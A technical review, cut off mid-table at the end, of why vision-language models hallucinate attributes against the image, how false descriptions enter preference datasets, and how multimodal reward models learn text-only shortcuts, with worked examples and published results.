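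Models do better when the altered attribute is colour. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten models on 493 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana. At the last layer, the visible colour ranked above the usual one in 58 per cent of cases for InternVL2-8B and 96 per cent for LLaVA-OneVision. A colour that covers a whole banana may be stronger evidence than one extra leg. Larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than smaller ones. On Vo and colleagues' test, however, larger open models gave the familiar answer more often.

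Tests that show models a blue banana or a five-legged puma use images that contradict a very strong prior. A grey fence is less unusual, so error rates on these tests are weak evidence of how often models get ordinary colours wrong.

### False assumptions in the prompt

The prompt itself can make a false answer likely. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark called HalluScope to compare this effect with that of objects that often appear together. For each photograph, they looked for an absent object that would fit the scene. They scored each candidate by its pointwise mutual information with every object in the photograph,

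PMI(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ),

where p(a, b) is the share of photographs that contain both objects. PMI is high when two objects appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The candidate with the highest total that was absent from the photograph became the plausible object.

One photograph of a baseball game shows a bat but no baseball cap. The models had to say whether it contained a bat, a statue and a cap. Then came a question that assumed the cap was there: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" A language model judged whether the answer rejected that assumption. The percentages of correct answers for one set of 3,000 photographs were:

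| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | False assumption rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Khayatan and colleagues infer from the first two columns that the models perceive images well enough and that text causes most of the errors. But the questions in those columns are easy to answer without examining the image closely, because the present object often appears with the plausible one and the random object is unrelated to the scene. A model that recognized only a baseball game could guess that there was a bat and no statue.

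The last two columns are better evidence, because both questions concern the same absent object in the same photograph. LLaVA-1.5 correctly denied the object 54.6 per cent of the time when asked about it directly, but only 6.3 per cent of the time when the question assumed it was there. The model's image encoder does not receive the prompt, so it produces the same vectors both times and cannot have caused the drop. The question format may have caused some of it, since the model has to correct the question's premise instead of answering "no". Asking about the logo on an absent statue would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

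Even a correct label can reduce a model's accuracy. When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above each altered picture, such as "Adidas" above the logo with four stripes, average accuracy fell by 4.49 points.

### Four stages from evidence to answer

A wrong answer does not show where the model went wrong. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, tried to find out with captions that have one word missing. In their main example, the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The image shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, but a model may still write "volleyball". They divided the task into four stages:

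1. Finding the evidence: "Is soccer being played in the image?"
2. Linking it to the right people: "Are the women playing soccer?" and "Are the men playing volleyball?"
3. Rejecting the misleading alternative: "Are the women playing volleyball?" and "Are the men playing soccer?"
4. Filling in the missing word.

These tests measure what the model can answer, and Fang and colleagues do not claim that it follows the same steps internally. They compared two groups of captions, all of which the model completed wrongly from the text alone. After receiving the image, the model kept the wrong word in the biased group and corrected it in the other. Across four models, scores on the biased group were 9.8 points lower on the first stage, 10.7 on the second and 33.7 on the third.

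They conclude that rejecting misleading alternatives is a critical step. But the large gap could also come from a tendency to answer "yes", since the correct answer is "yes" at the first two stages and "no" at the third. In the biased group, Gemma 3 4B scored 87.5 per cent on the second stage and 16.1 per cent on the third, which is what such a tendency would produce. Mixing true and false statements within each stage would separate the two explanations.

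Fang and colleagues also measured how strongly the text favoured the wrong word:

prior score = P(wrong word | text) / (P(wrong word | text) + P(correct word | text))

The score for "white" is 0.60 / 0.66, or 0.91, with the first set of probabilities for the fence, and 0.98 after the opening about Kentucky. In the main analysis of 2,839 captions, all five models were less likely to choose the correct word when the score was higher.

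Models that passed the first three stages, by answering every question about the picture correctly, rarely wrote the wrong word afterwards, and the prior had a much smaller effect on them. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B then completed 97.7 per cent of captions correctly when the score was below 0.99 (one error in 43 captions) and 89.9 per cent when it was higher (ten errors in 99). For the other four models, the difference was between 1.8 and 3.9 percentage points.

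### Failing to see or failing to use

When a model names the wrong colour, the image encoder may have lost the colour, the language model may not have used it, or the language prior may have outweighed it. Two kinds of experiment can help distinguish these explanations. One trains a simple classifier to predict the colour from the model's internal vectors. The other weakens the prior while leaving the image unchanged.

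| Explanation | Can a classifier read the detail from the encoder's output? | Does a weaker prior correct the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder lost the detail | No | Only by luck |
| The language model did not use it | Yes | No |
| The prior outweighed it | Yes | Yes |

Vo and colleagues ran the first experiment on a version of LLaVA-OneVision whose language model has only 0.5 billion parameters. A classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals in 95.26 per cent of test pictures using the encoder's output, and in 89.08 per cent using the last layer of the language model. The full model scored 49.71 per cent, no better than chance, and almost always answered "four".

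An image generator had added the fifth leg to every five-legged animal, so the classifier may have picked up traces of the editing instead of counting legs. The result is therefore weaker evidence against a failure of the encoder than it appears. A second test avoids this problem by using four or five plain rectangles. The classifier reached 99.42 per cent on this test, and the full model only 65.52 per cent. A strong prior cannot easily explain that gap, because nobody expects a picture to contain four rectangles. This small model apparently failed to use information that its encoder had captured.

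Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested whether models encode colour less well when they get it wrong. They measured how much a model's internal state changed when a banana was blue instead of yellow. In most models, the change was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. Classifiers could also identify the colour from early layers about equally well in both groups. The exception was LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose internal state changed 1.20 times as much when it answered correctly, so weak encoding may cause some of its errors. That figure is based on only 33 wrong answers, and the 13-billion-parameter version showed the opposite pattern. Still, the title's claim that the errors are "not perceptual blindness" is least certain for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

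They then copied internal states from a run with the ordinary banana into a run with the blue one. In nine models, this changed between 60 and 84 per cent of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Copying only the states for the image tokens was usually almost as effective, while copying only those for the text did almost nothing. This suggests that the colour reaches the answer through the image tokens. But the experiment turned right answers into wrong ones, so it does not show what causes the models' own mistakes. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to correct mistakes by adjusting early layers, the best improvement was 3.8 per cent.

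In the second experiment, Fang and colleagues reworded captions without changing their meaning. One caption began "A man in a __ shirt and a man in an orange shirt". A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters filled the blank with "blue", which had a prior score above 0.9999. After they reworded the caption as "Men jump in the air, one wearing a __ shirt and the other orange", the score fell to 0.88 and the model answered "yellow". Read as odds, these scores mean the text favoured "blue" by more than 9,999 to 1 before the rewording and by about 7 to 1 after it. The image was the same, but its effect was now large enough to change the answer.

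This is the most direct evidence that a prior can outweigh what a model has detected in an image. Fang and colleagues selected 100 such pairs for each model, so the examples show that this happens but not how often. They also caution that rewording changes more than the prior. Some biased answers began with an earlier failure, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to confirm the relevant evidence in 36 per cent of its biased cases.

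No single explanation therefore covers every error. The encoder may well lose small or subtle details, such as the last digit of a bus number. Tests with recoloured bananas do not check for this.

### Useful priors and bias toward the image

A prior can help when the image provides only weak evidence. If someone photographs the horses at dusk, the image might only double the odds of "grey" against "white", from 0.10 to 0.20. "White" would still be five times as likely, and if most such fences really are white, it is the best guess available. "Fork" was also a reasonable guess for the knife-and-plate photograph that Zhou and colleagues covered with noise. Such a guess becomes a hallucination when the model's output presents it as something visible in the image. Fang and colleagues warn that suppressing the influence of language could also remove knowledge that models need.

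The image can also bias answers that should come from general knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When the models were asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was, their accuracy was at most 7.3 points lower than with an ordinary strawberry. When they were asked what colour a strawberry usually is, their accuracy fell to between 17.7 and 55.7 per cent, because they often gave the colour in the picture. Training a model to rely more on the image for every question could make this error more common.

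Lietzow and colleagues traced models' answers about an object's usual colour to a small group of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. When they switched off between 2.5 and 4.8 per cent of the heads, 68 to 96 per cent of answers about the usual colour changed to the visible colour, while at most 7.5 per cent of answers about the visible colour changed. They used only pictures for which the model had answered both kinds of question correctly, so the experiment shows how models recall a usual colour on request. It is still unknown whether the same heads make a model describe a grey fence as white.

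## How false descriptions enter chosen and rejected responses

Models write most of the responses in preference datasets, so the language prior that makes a model call a grey fence white can also put that error into the data. The harm depends on whether the error is in the chosen or the rejected response and on what the other response contains.

### Four pairs about one fence

Suppose an annotator compares two descriptions of the photograph of brown horses beside a grey fence. Four kinds of pair can result:

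| Chosen | Rejected | Kind of pair | What it teaches about the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | white | Sound | Prefer the visible colour to the expected one |
| white | grey | Reversed | Prefer the expected colour to the visible one |
| white | blue | Both false | Prefer a likely error to an unlikely one |
| grey | grey | Decided by style | Nothing, because the label depends on something else |

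A reversed pair can do more damage than one wrong label suggests. Let d be the score of the description with "grey" minus the score of the one with "white" (in DPO, the difference between their implicit rewards). A sound pair has the loss −log σ(d) and pushes d up with strength σ(−d). A reversed pair pushes d down with strength σ(d). Once a model favours "grey" by 1.5, these strengths are 0.18 and 0.82, so one reversed pair outweighs four sound ones. If a share q of the labels is correct, the two pushes balance at

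d = log( q / (1 − q) ).

When 82 per cent of the labels are correct, d settles at about 1.5. If fewer than half are correct, d becomes negative and the model learns to prefer "white".

If an object is grey and the two responses call it white and blue, choosing "white" may be defensible because white is closer to grey. But training on this pair still rewards a false colour. Zhou and colleagues designed their preference dataset, POVID, partly to avoid this problem. They argue that a model comparing two wrong answers may not learn to connect the image with the right one.

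When both descriptions say "grey", style may decide the label. Style can also differ in a sound pair, where the model may learn it instead of the colour. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, split the difference between two responses into three parts:

Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n

Y_p is the behaviour that people prefer, such as naming the right colour. Y_s is a shallow pattern that happens to accompany the label, such as a word that is more common in chosen responses. Y_n is random variation in phrasing, which does not bias what the model learns but means it needs more pairs to learn the preferred behaviour. The amount of each in a dataset depends on how its developers make the pairs.

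### People correct a model's answer

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues collected about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. Annotators rewrote the parts that did not match the image and left the rest unchanged. The corrected answer became the chosen response, and Muffin's original the rejected one. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2 per cent of the corrections, positions for 20.3, numbers for 16.5 and other attributes for 10.0.

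If Muffin describes a grey fence as "white" and the annotator corrects the colour, the pair is sound. If the annotator overlooks the error, "white" stays in both responses. The pair then neither penalizes the error nor clearly rewards it, although the word's probabilities may not cancel exactly if an earlier correction changed the preceding text. An annotator who misjudges the colour can also add a new error to the chosen response.

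The chosen and rejected responses share most of their wording, so they can't differ much in style. This may help explain why 200 corrected pairs reduced hallucination about as much as a set of ranked answers roughly ten times as large. The styles can still differ where the wording changed, because a person wrote the corrections in the chosen response and a model wrote the text they replaced.

### A model scores or checks sampled answers

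Human corrections are expensive, so many developers use a model as the annotator. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes one such dataset, which first appeared with *Silkie* (2023) and has about 82,400 prompts and 399,400 preference pairs. At least four models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, answered each prompt. GPT-4V then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations. Li and colleagues averaged the three ratings, marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen, and discarded ties.

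A false attribute can get into the chosen response even when GPT-4V notices it. Suppose a detailed description with a white fence gets 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, while a short one with a grey fence gets 3, 4 and 5. The averages are 4.33 and 4.00, so the false description wins. (These ratings are invented.)

In another pair, about a real photograph of cows, the chosen answer was long and wrongly called the picture black and white. GPT-4V identified the mistake and gave the answer 3 for faithfulness, but the answer's average score was still 4.00. The rejected answer, "a cow and a calf, both standing in a barn", averaged 2.33 because GPT-4V judged that there was no calf. If GPT-4V was right about the calf, both answers were false. All the human annotators who checked this pair disagreed with GPT-4V's preference.

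GPT-4V can also get an attribute wrong itself. One prompt asked, "Is there an analog clock with a white frame on the wall?" The rejected answer said yes and gave the clock's location, which the human annotators agreed was accurate. The chosen answer denied that the clock existed, but GPT-4V gave it 5 on all three ratings, so the pair ranks the false answer above the accurate one.

The answers also differ in style because different models wrote them. GPT-4V, which rated the answers, was also one of the 12 models that wrote them, and its own answers got the highest average rating for faithfulness, 4.60, against 3.58 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It may well have made fewer errors, but Li and colleagues caution that its ratings may also favour detailed answers and answers that resemble its own. When they trained Qwen-VL-Chat on pairs in which GPT-4V's answer always won, the model's perception score on MME,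 a general benchmark, fell from 1,439 to 1,210, because it gave detailed answers to questions that required a fixed format. Always choosing the longest answer also lowered the score, whereas using GPT-4V's ratings as labels raised it to 1,540, so the ratings reflect more than a preference for length.

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the difference in authorship by having one model answer the same prompt several times with different random seeds. A language model splits each answer into single claims and turns them into questions such as "Is the fence white?" A vision-language model, the labeller, answers each question. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as an error. The answer with fewer detected errors becomes the chosen response. Yu and colleagues then drop pairs until the average difference in length is less than one word.

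The label depends on the number of detected errors, so the chosen response can still contain errors. Suppose an image shows brown horses beside a grey fence. One answer describes brown horses and a white fence, and another describes black horses and a grey fence. If the labeller rejects "black" but accepts "white", the first answer is chosen, and the pair favours the correct colour for the horses but the wrong one for the fence. The labeller could well make this mistake, since the models in Zhang and colleagues' tests often accepted false colours, though they were much smaller than the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT that Yu and colleagues mainly used.

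Yu and colleagues also tested the effect of taking the chosen and rejected responses from different sources. After they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLAIF-V pairs built from the prompts in the RLHF-V dataset, 10.1 per cent of its descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object. When they replaced the chosen responses with RLHF-V's human-corrected answers, the rate was 25.7 per cent, even though the corrected answers were more accurate. They suspect that the change introduced shallow patterns, but the experiment does not rule out another explanation. The corrected answers originally came from other models, so they may have been less relevant to the mistakes that LLaVA-1.5 makes.

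### A model injects errors into a reference answer

For POVID, Zhou and colleagues took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's training data and used the existing answers, which they assumed to be correct, as the chosen responses. They gave GPT-4V each image and its answer, and GPT-4V wrote a similar but false version as the rejected response. The prompt suggested adding objects that often appear in such scenes, changing numbers or relations, and changing attributes such as colour.

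This gives a sound pair if the reference answer is right. But GPT-4 wrote these answers without seeing the images, so it could have guessed the fence's colour. If the fence is grey and GPT-4 guessed "white", both answers are false when GPT-4V changes the colour to "blue", and the pair is reversed when GPT-4V changes it to "grey". The prompt should discourage the change to "grey" because it asks for an answer that contradicts the image, but it also presents the original as the standard caption.

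The injection can change a response's style as well as its facts. In one example, the original describes two men in a boat, one of them in a headscarf watching television. GPT-4V's version adds fishing poles, leaves out the headscarf and ends with a remark about a "relaxing day on the water". If additions like these are common, a model may recognize the rejected response from its wording alone, a shortcut discussed in the next section.

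Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on several datasets. The model's CHAIRs rate fell from 66.8 per cent before training to 56.3 per cent with VLFeedback, 44.6 per cent with RLHF-V and 39.6 per cent with POVID's injected errors. These results are not a ranking of the four ways of making pairs, because the datasets differ greatly in size and prompts. CHAIRs also measures only hallucinated objects, although many of the injected errors concern attributes.

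### Hiding or damaging the image

Another way to get a bad answer is to make the image harder to see, so that the model relies more on its language prior. Zhou and colleagues did this in a second stage of POVID by adding noise to the image during training. At each position, they gave the model the noisy image and the chosen response up to that point, then added its most likely next word to the rejected response. If the chosen response reads "Two brown horses stand beside a grey fence", the noisy image might lead the model to produce "white" instead of "grey" while most other words stay the same.

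The chosen and rejected responses therefore differ little in style, and the error is one the model itself tends to make. However, the loss penalizes "white" given the noisy image, where it may be a sensible guess. Any improvement on the clean image depends on whether what the model learns from the noisy one transfers. Too much noise also makes the model write about pixels. This method alone reduced the CHAIRs rate to 50.4 per cent, and combining it with injected errors reduced the rate to 31.8 per cent.

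Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, hid part of the image instead. They had LLaVA-1.5 write some of the rejected responses using only the 500 visual tokens, out of 576, that received the least attention. If those tokens still show the fence, the model may correctly call it grey, and training then penalizes a true statement. GPT-4V wrote most of the captions used as chosen responses in these pairs, so the chosen and rejected responses usually come from different models and probably differ in style.

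Fu and colleagues describe another method, SeVa, that avoids this difference. The same model writes both responses, the chosen one from the clean image and the rejected one from a noisy image. But if the model calls the fence white even when given the clean image, the chosen response contains the error that training should remove. In their tests, SeVa raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs rate from 51.2 to 54.6 per cent, though it improved the model's answers to AMBER's yes-or-no questions. They attribute the uneven result to SeVa's training data, which consists mainly of questions and answers. Errors in the chosen responses could also have contributed.

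### When the annotator shares the generator's prior

An annotator model trained on similar text may also assign a high probability to a white fence. Its errors then follow a pattern, which matters more than how many there are.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs that each compare a fence's true colour with a false one, and the annotator gets 200 of them wrong. If the errors are random, about 80 per cent of the labels are correct for fences of every colour. By the formula above, training still favours the true colour, settling at log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4, but the preference is weaker than it would be with error-free labels.

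Now suppose that 250 of the photographs show grey fences, and that all 200 errors occur there because the annotator expects white. The labels for the other 750 photographs are all correct, but only 20 per cent of the labels for grey fences are. Training then settles at −1.4 for the grey fences, so the model learns to prefer "white". The annotator's overall accuracy is 80 per cent in both cases, and collecting more labels from it would not help.

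Adding annotators helps only if they make different mistakes. If three annotators are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If all three mistake the same grey fences for white ones, the vote is wrong as often as each annotator alone. The generator makes this worse because it writes "white fence" most often for photographs where the prior is most misleading, which are also the ones where an annotator with the same prior is least reliable.

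Yu and colleagues found some evidence of a shared prior when they tested RLHF-V. They measured how often models invented the ten most common living-room objects, such as chairs and couches. LLaVA-1.5's rate was 25.2 per cent across all images and 41.8 per cent in living rooms, while GPT-4V's was 8.2 per cent and 19.4 per cent. GPT-4V's rate also rose in bathrooms, but by only about one point or less in kitchens and streets. VLFeedback used LLaVA-1.5 to write answers and GPT-4V to rate them, so both the writer and the annotator tended somewhat to add objects that suit the scene. These figures cover only objects that the models mentioned in their own descriptions, so finding out whether GPT-4V also approves another model's false colours would require comparing the two models' errors on the same images.

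Labels can still be useful when the labeller shares a prior with the model that wrote the answers. In one RLAIF-V experiment, OmniLMM, a model with 12 billion parameters, labelled its own answers. After training, people found hallucinations in 35.6 per cent of its answers, down from 52.7 per cent. Asking about one claim at a time may have helped by removing the surrounding text that made the error likely. For example, the question "Is the fence white?" leaves out the opening about a pretty farm in Kentucky. Differences between the samples also help, because the labeller can still reject errors that its prior does not favour.

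### How often people agree with the labels

Li and colleagues checked VLFeedback by asking people to compare 200 pairs of answers. They agreed with GPT-4V's preference 76 per cent of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V is a reliable substitute for human annotators. However, the comparison concerned overall quality, which includes things people can reasonably disagree about, such as tone. The same people might still agree about the colour of a fence, so the result does not show how accurately GPT-4V judges attributes.

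RLAIF-V reports 96.7 per cent agreement for its own pairs, but it used a more lenient test, which counted a label as correct if people preferred the chosen response or judged the two equal. VLFeedback's agreement on the same test was 92.3 per cent. When the labeller rated whole answers instead of separate claims, agreement fell to 66.7 per cent, and training on those pairs barely reduced LLaVA-1.5's rate of invented objects. This is good evidence for checking claims separately, even if the 96.7 per cent figure is generous.

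The teams that built VLFeedback and RLAIF-V did these checks themselves. An agreement rate also combines errors of every type, so a dataset could score well overall and still have many reversed pairs about colour.

### Checking released pairs with model judges

In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) checked an existing dataset of 8,386 pairs from HSA-DPO, an earlier method that accounts for the severity of each error. In each pair, the rejected response is an original answer with known errors, and the chosen response is a rewrite meant to remove them. A rewrite can fail by keeping an old error or adding a new one.

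Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each rewrite was a clear improvement, given the image, both responses and a list of the original errors. Alqahtani and colleagues kept a pair if either judge approved it. The judges rejected 568 pairs (6.8 per cent) when the prompt contained only instructions, and 1,254 (15.0 per cent) when it also included two worked examples. At least 686 pairs therefore received a different verdict with the same images and responses, so neither percentage can be taken as the share of bad pairs in the dataset.

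The judges can be wrong, and no independent human audit accompanies their verdicts. The prompt told them which response was the intended improvement, which may have encouraged them to approve it. GPT-4o-mini also received the images at a low level of detail. A pair was kept if either judge approved it. If each judge independently missed 30 per cent of false colours, 51 per cent would get through under this rule, compared with 9 per cent if both judges had to approve.

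The check can also accept a rewrite that removes a false detail without correcting it. In one worked example, the original answer mentions a red umbrella and a dog, neither of which the image supports, and the approved rewrite says only that a child is holding an umbrella. By the same standard, "Two horses stand beside a fence" would be a good correction of "Two horses stand beside a white fence". Such a pair penalizes the false colour but teaches the model to omit the colour instead of reading it from the image.

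LLaVA-1.5-7B then generated repairs for the chosen responses in the rejected pairs. GPT-4.1-mini checked these repairs and approved 244 with the first prompt and 746 with the second. The repairs may also introduce false attributes, since LLaVA-1.5 often accepts false colours. They also come from a different source than the other chosen responses.

Alqahtani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the original pairs and on both judged sets. The Object HalBench and AMBER figures below are percentages, and lower is better for all of them except Cover.

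| Training | Pairs | Object HalBench CHAIRs | Object HalBench CHAIRi | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.00 | 15.72 | 35.90 | 51.70 |
| Standard DPO | 8,386 | 37.67 | 11.98 | 25.20 | 49.90 |
| HSA-DPO | 8,386 | 38.00 | 11.74 | 25.10 | 50.00 |
| Judged, instructions only | 8,062 | 36.00 | 10.41 | 25.50 | 49.60 |
| Judged, two examples | 7,874 | 40.33 | 12.81 | 26.90 | 50.40 |

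All four trained models invented fewer objects than the original model, but they also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present. On POPE's questions about objects that often occur together, the original model had the highest F1 score, 84.18, against 83.87 to 83.91 for the three trained models with valid results. The differences between training methods are small. The CHAIRs figures are consistent with a test of 300 descriptions. If 300 were tested, the better of the two judged models had five fewer faulty descriptions than standard DPO, and the other had eight more. The standard error of each rate would be about 2.8 percentage points, so chance could explain both differences. Alqahtani and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

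Even a reliable difference would not show that filtering caused it. The judged versions also included repaired responses, had fewer pairs and used a different loss:

L = −log σ( β(Δ − λS) )

Here Δ is the difference between the two log-probability ratios in the DPO loss, and S is the severity of the rejected response's errors on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the severity term shifts the input to σ by at most 0.05. At the start of training, this makes the gradient from the most severe errors only about 2.5 per cent larger, so the new loss probably had little effect. The repairs may have had a larger effect, since they supplied about 3 per cent of the pairs in one judged set and 9 per cent in the other.

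To test filtering directly, researchers could use standard DPO to train one model on the 7,818 pairs that the judges first accepted and another on 7,818 pairs drawn at random from the full dataset. People would also need to check a sample of the accepted and rejected pairs, and record errors about colour, number and material separately from errors about objects.

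## How reward models learn to score text without using the image

A preference dataset can have a correct label on every pair and still teach a reward model the wrong rule. Suppose every chosen response is accurate, as in "Two brown horses stand beside a grey fence". A model writes each rejected response by changing one fact and adding a remark about the mood, as in "Two brown horses stand beside a white fence, enjoying a peaceful afternoon". A reward model can fit these labels by checking each response against the image, but it can fit them equally well by giving a low score to any response with a remark about the mood. The second rule is a text-only shortcut, a pattern in the wording that predicts the preference label without the image.

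The training loss is the same for both rules. If the colour adds a to the difference between the two scores and the remark adds b, the loss is −log σ(a + b). The loss is 0.049 whether a = 3 and b = 0 or a = 0 and b = 3.

The rule that training favours depends on how strongly each signal appears in the model's internal vectors. In a simple linear model that starts with all weights at zero, a signal's share of the score difference grows with the square of its strength, because a stronger signal gets a larger weight and that weight is then multiplied by the stronger signal. If the remark is three times as strong as the colour, it supplies 2.7 of a total difference of 3, and the colour supplies 0.3. If the remark appears in the accurate response instead, the difference becomes 0.3 − 2.7 = −2.4, and the model predicts that labellers would prefer the accurate response only 8% of the time.

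### Removing the images

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues tested whether reward models learn such shortcuts from real datasets. They built reward models from InternVL2-8B and trained each on a single dataset, either VLFeedback (79,258 training prompts), POVID (16,336) or RLHF-V (5,265). They kept the vision encoder fixed and trained the connector, the language model and the new scoring layer. No image appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model scored the chosen response higher.

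| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The reward models averaged 91.4 per cent accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1 per cent on the others. The model trained on POVID was perfect on POVID's test pairs and slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. Dataset size explains little of the gap. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 training prompts, the model's average accuracy on the other two datasets was 78.8 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent with all the prompts.

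A drop across datasets does not have to come from shortcuts, however. VLFeedback's labels combine helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, while RLHF-V's reflect factual corrections, so a model that learned one standard perfectly would sometimes disagree with the other. Removing the images is a more direct test:

| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Mean loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
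| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| Without images | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

A model that never saw an image agreed with POVID's labels on 398 of 400 test pairs. On RLHF-V, it lost 1.5 points, or six pairs out of 400, which could be chance. Models trained with images also did nearly as well without them.

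Some of this text-only accuracy is legitimate, because a model doesn't need the image to detect that a response contradicts itself or fails to answer the question. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *BaseReward* that adding text-only preference data improved a reward model's judgement of responses about images. Such text-based skills should carry over to new datasets. But the text-only models did badly on datasets they had not trained on, so much of what they had learned must have been specific to one dataset.

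### Accuracy when the shortcut fails

Li and colleagues also measured how a normal reward model, trained with images, performs where the text-only shortcut gives the wrong answer. They compared it with a text-only model that started from the same weights and trained on the same pairs without the images. Both models then judged test pairs from a different dataset. The pairs that the text-only model got right form the shortcut-success subset, and the pairs it got wrong form the shortcut-fail subset. Shortcut-Failure Degradation, or SFD, is the difference in the normal model's accuracy between them:

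SFD = accuracy on the shortcut-success subset − accuracy on the shortcut-fail subset

Suppose the text-only model is right on 240 of 400 pairs, and the normal model is right on 204 of those 240 (85.0 per cent) and 73 of the other 160 (45.6 per cent). The normal model's overall accuracy is 69 per cent, and its SFD, the difference between the two percentages, is 39.4 points. These figures are invented but close to the real averages. Across the six combinations of training and test datasets, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points, with a mean of 39.5. Li and colleagues conclude that text-only shortcuts dominate the models' scores.

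An SFD well above zero is strong evidence of shared errors, but wrong labels can also produce it. For example, suppose a reward model relies on the image alone and judges every pair correctly, while a text-only model judges 70 per cent of pairs correctly. If 10 per cent of the labels are reversed at random, the image-based model agrees with 95.5 per cent of the labels in the shortcut-success subset and 79.4 per cent in the shortcut-fail subset, because reversed labels are more common in the second. Its SFD is 16 points, although it uses no text-only shortcut. If 24 per cent of the labels are reversed, its SFD is about 30 points.

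People disagreed with VLFeedback's labels 24 per cent of the time. Some of these disagreements may not be labelling errors, but label noise could account for a good part of the SFD on that dataset. Checking the labels in the shortcut-fail subsets by hand would show how much of the SFD comes from label noise.

### Length, added detail and authorship

Response length is the most obvious text-only shortcut. The chosen response was the longer one in 67.8 per cent of RLHF-V's pairs, 59.8 per cent of VLFeedback's and 31.5 per cent of POVID's. A rule based on length alone would get at most about two-thirds of the labels right, far below the accuracy of the text-only models. Li and colleagues also dropped test pairs until chosen and rejected responses were equally long overall, and the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. Length does not explain the results across datasets either. A model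 that had learned only to prefer longer responses from RLHF-V would get about 32 per cent of POVID's pairs right, but the model trained on RLHF-V got 75 per cent.

In POVID, GPT-4V created the rejected responses by injecting errors into reference answers. Li and colleagues found that the injected text often included description unrelated to the question, such as the remark about a "relaxing day on the water" in the boat example, and that the models had learned to associate such description with bad responses. When Li and colleagues slightly edited both responses in one pair, neither the normal model nor the text-only model scored the correct one higher. They constructed this single example themselves, so it shows how the shortcut works but not how often it determines a score.

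A reward model can also learn the style of the models that wrote the chosen responses. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that in MM-RLHF, a dataset of answers ranked by people, these responses often come from the stronger models. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues usually sample both responses in a pair from the same model. Training on 83,000 pairs from their data gave an overall accuracy of 78.5 per cent on three reward-model benchmarks, against 73.2 per cent for RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V also takes both responses from one model, so at least part of the advantage must have another source, possibly the reference answer that Zhang and colleagues gave to the judge.

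Li and colleagues suggest that reward models learn text-only shortcuts first because an image contains a lot of fine detail, while the text states a few things directly. They tested this by having the encoder split each image into more sub-images, which makes small details easier to read. Accuracy across datasets generally rose for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V. But going from 6 to 12 sub-images barely reduced their SFD, so better access to visual detail did not by itself stop the models from relying on text-only shortcuts.

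### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Since a reward model can learn little about images from pairs whose labels are obvious from the text, Li and colleagues reduce the weight of those pairs during training. They train two reward models side by side from the same starting weights. The main model receives the images and the auxiliary model does not. For each pair, L is the main model's loss and L_t the auxiliary model's loss. The weight of the pair, which they call the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient, is

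SFC = L_t / (L + L_t),

and the main model trains on SFC × L instead of L. The coefficient is a fixed number within each update, so training cannot lower the loss by changing the coefficient itself. After training, they discard the auxiliary model, and the main model runs like any other reward model.

Three pairs show the effect. Suppose the main model favours the chosen response by 1.5 in each, so that L is 0.20.

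| Pair | Auxiliary model's score difference | L_t | SFC |
|---|---|---|---|
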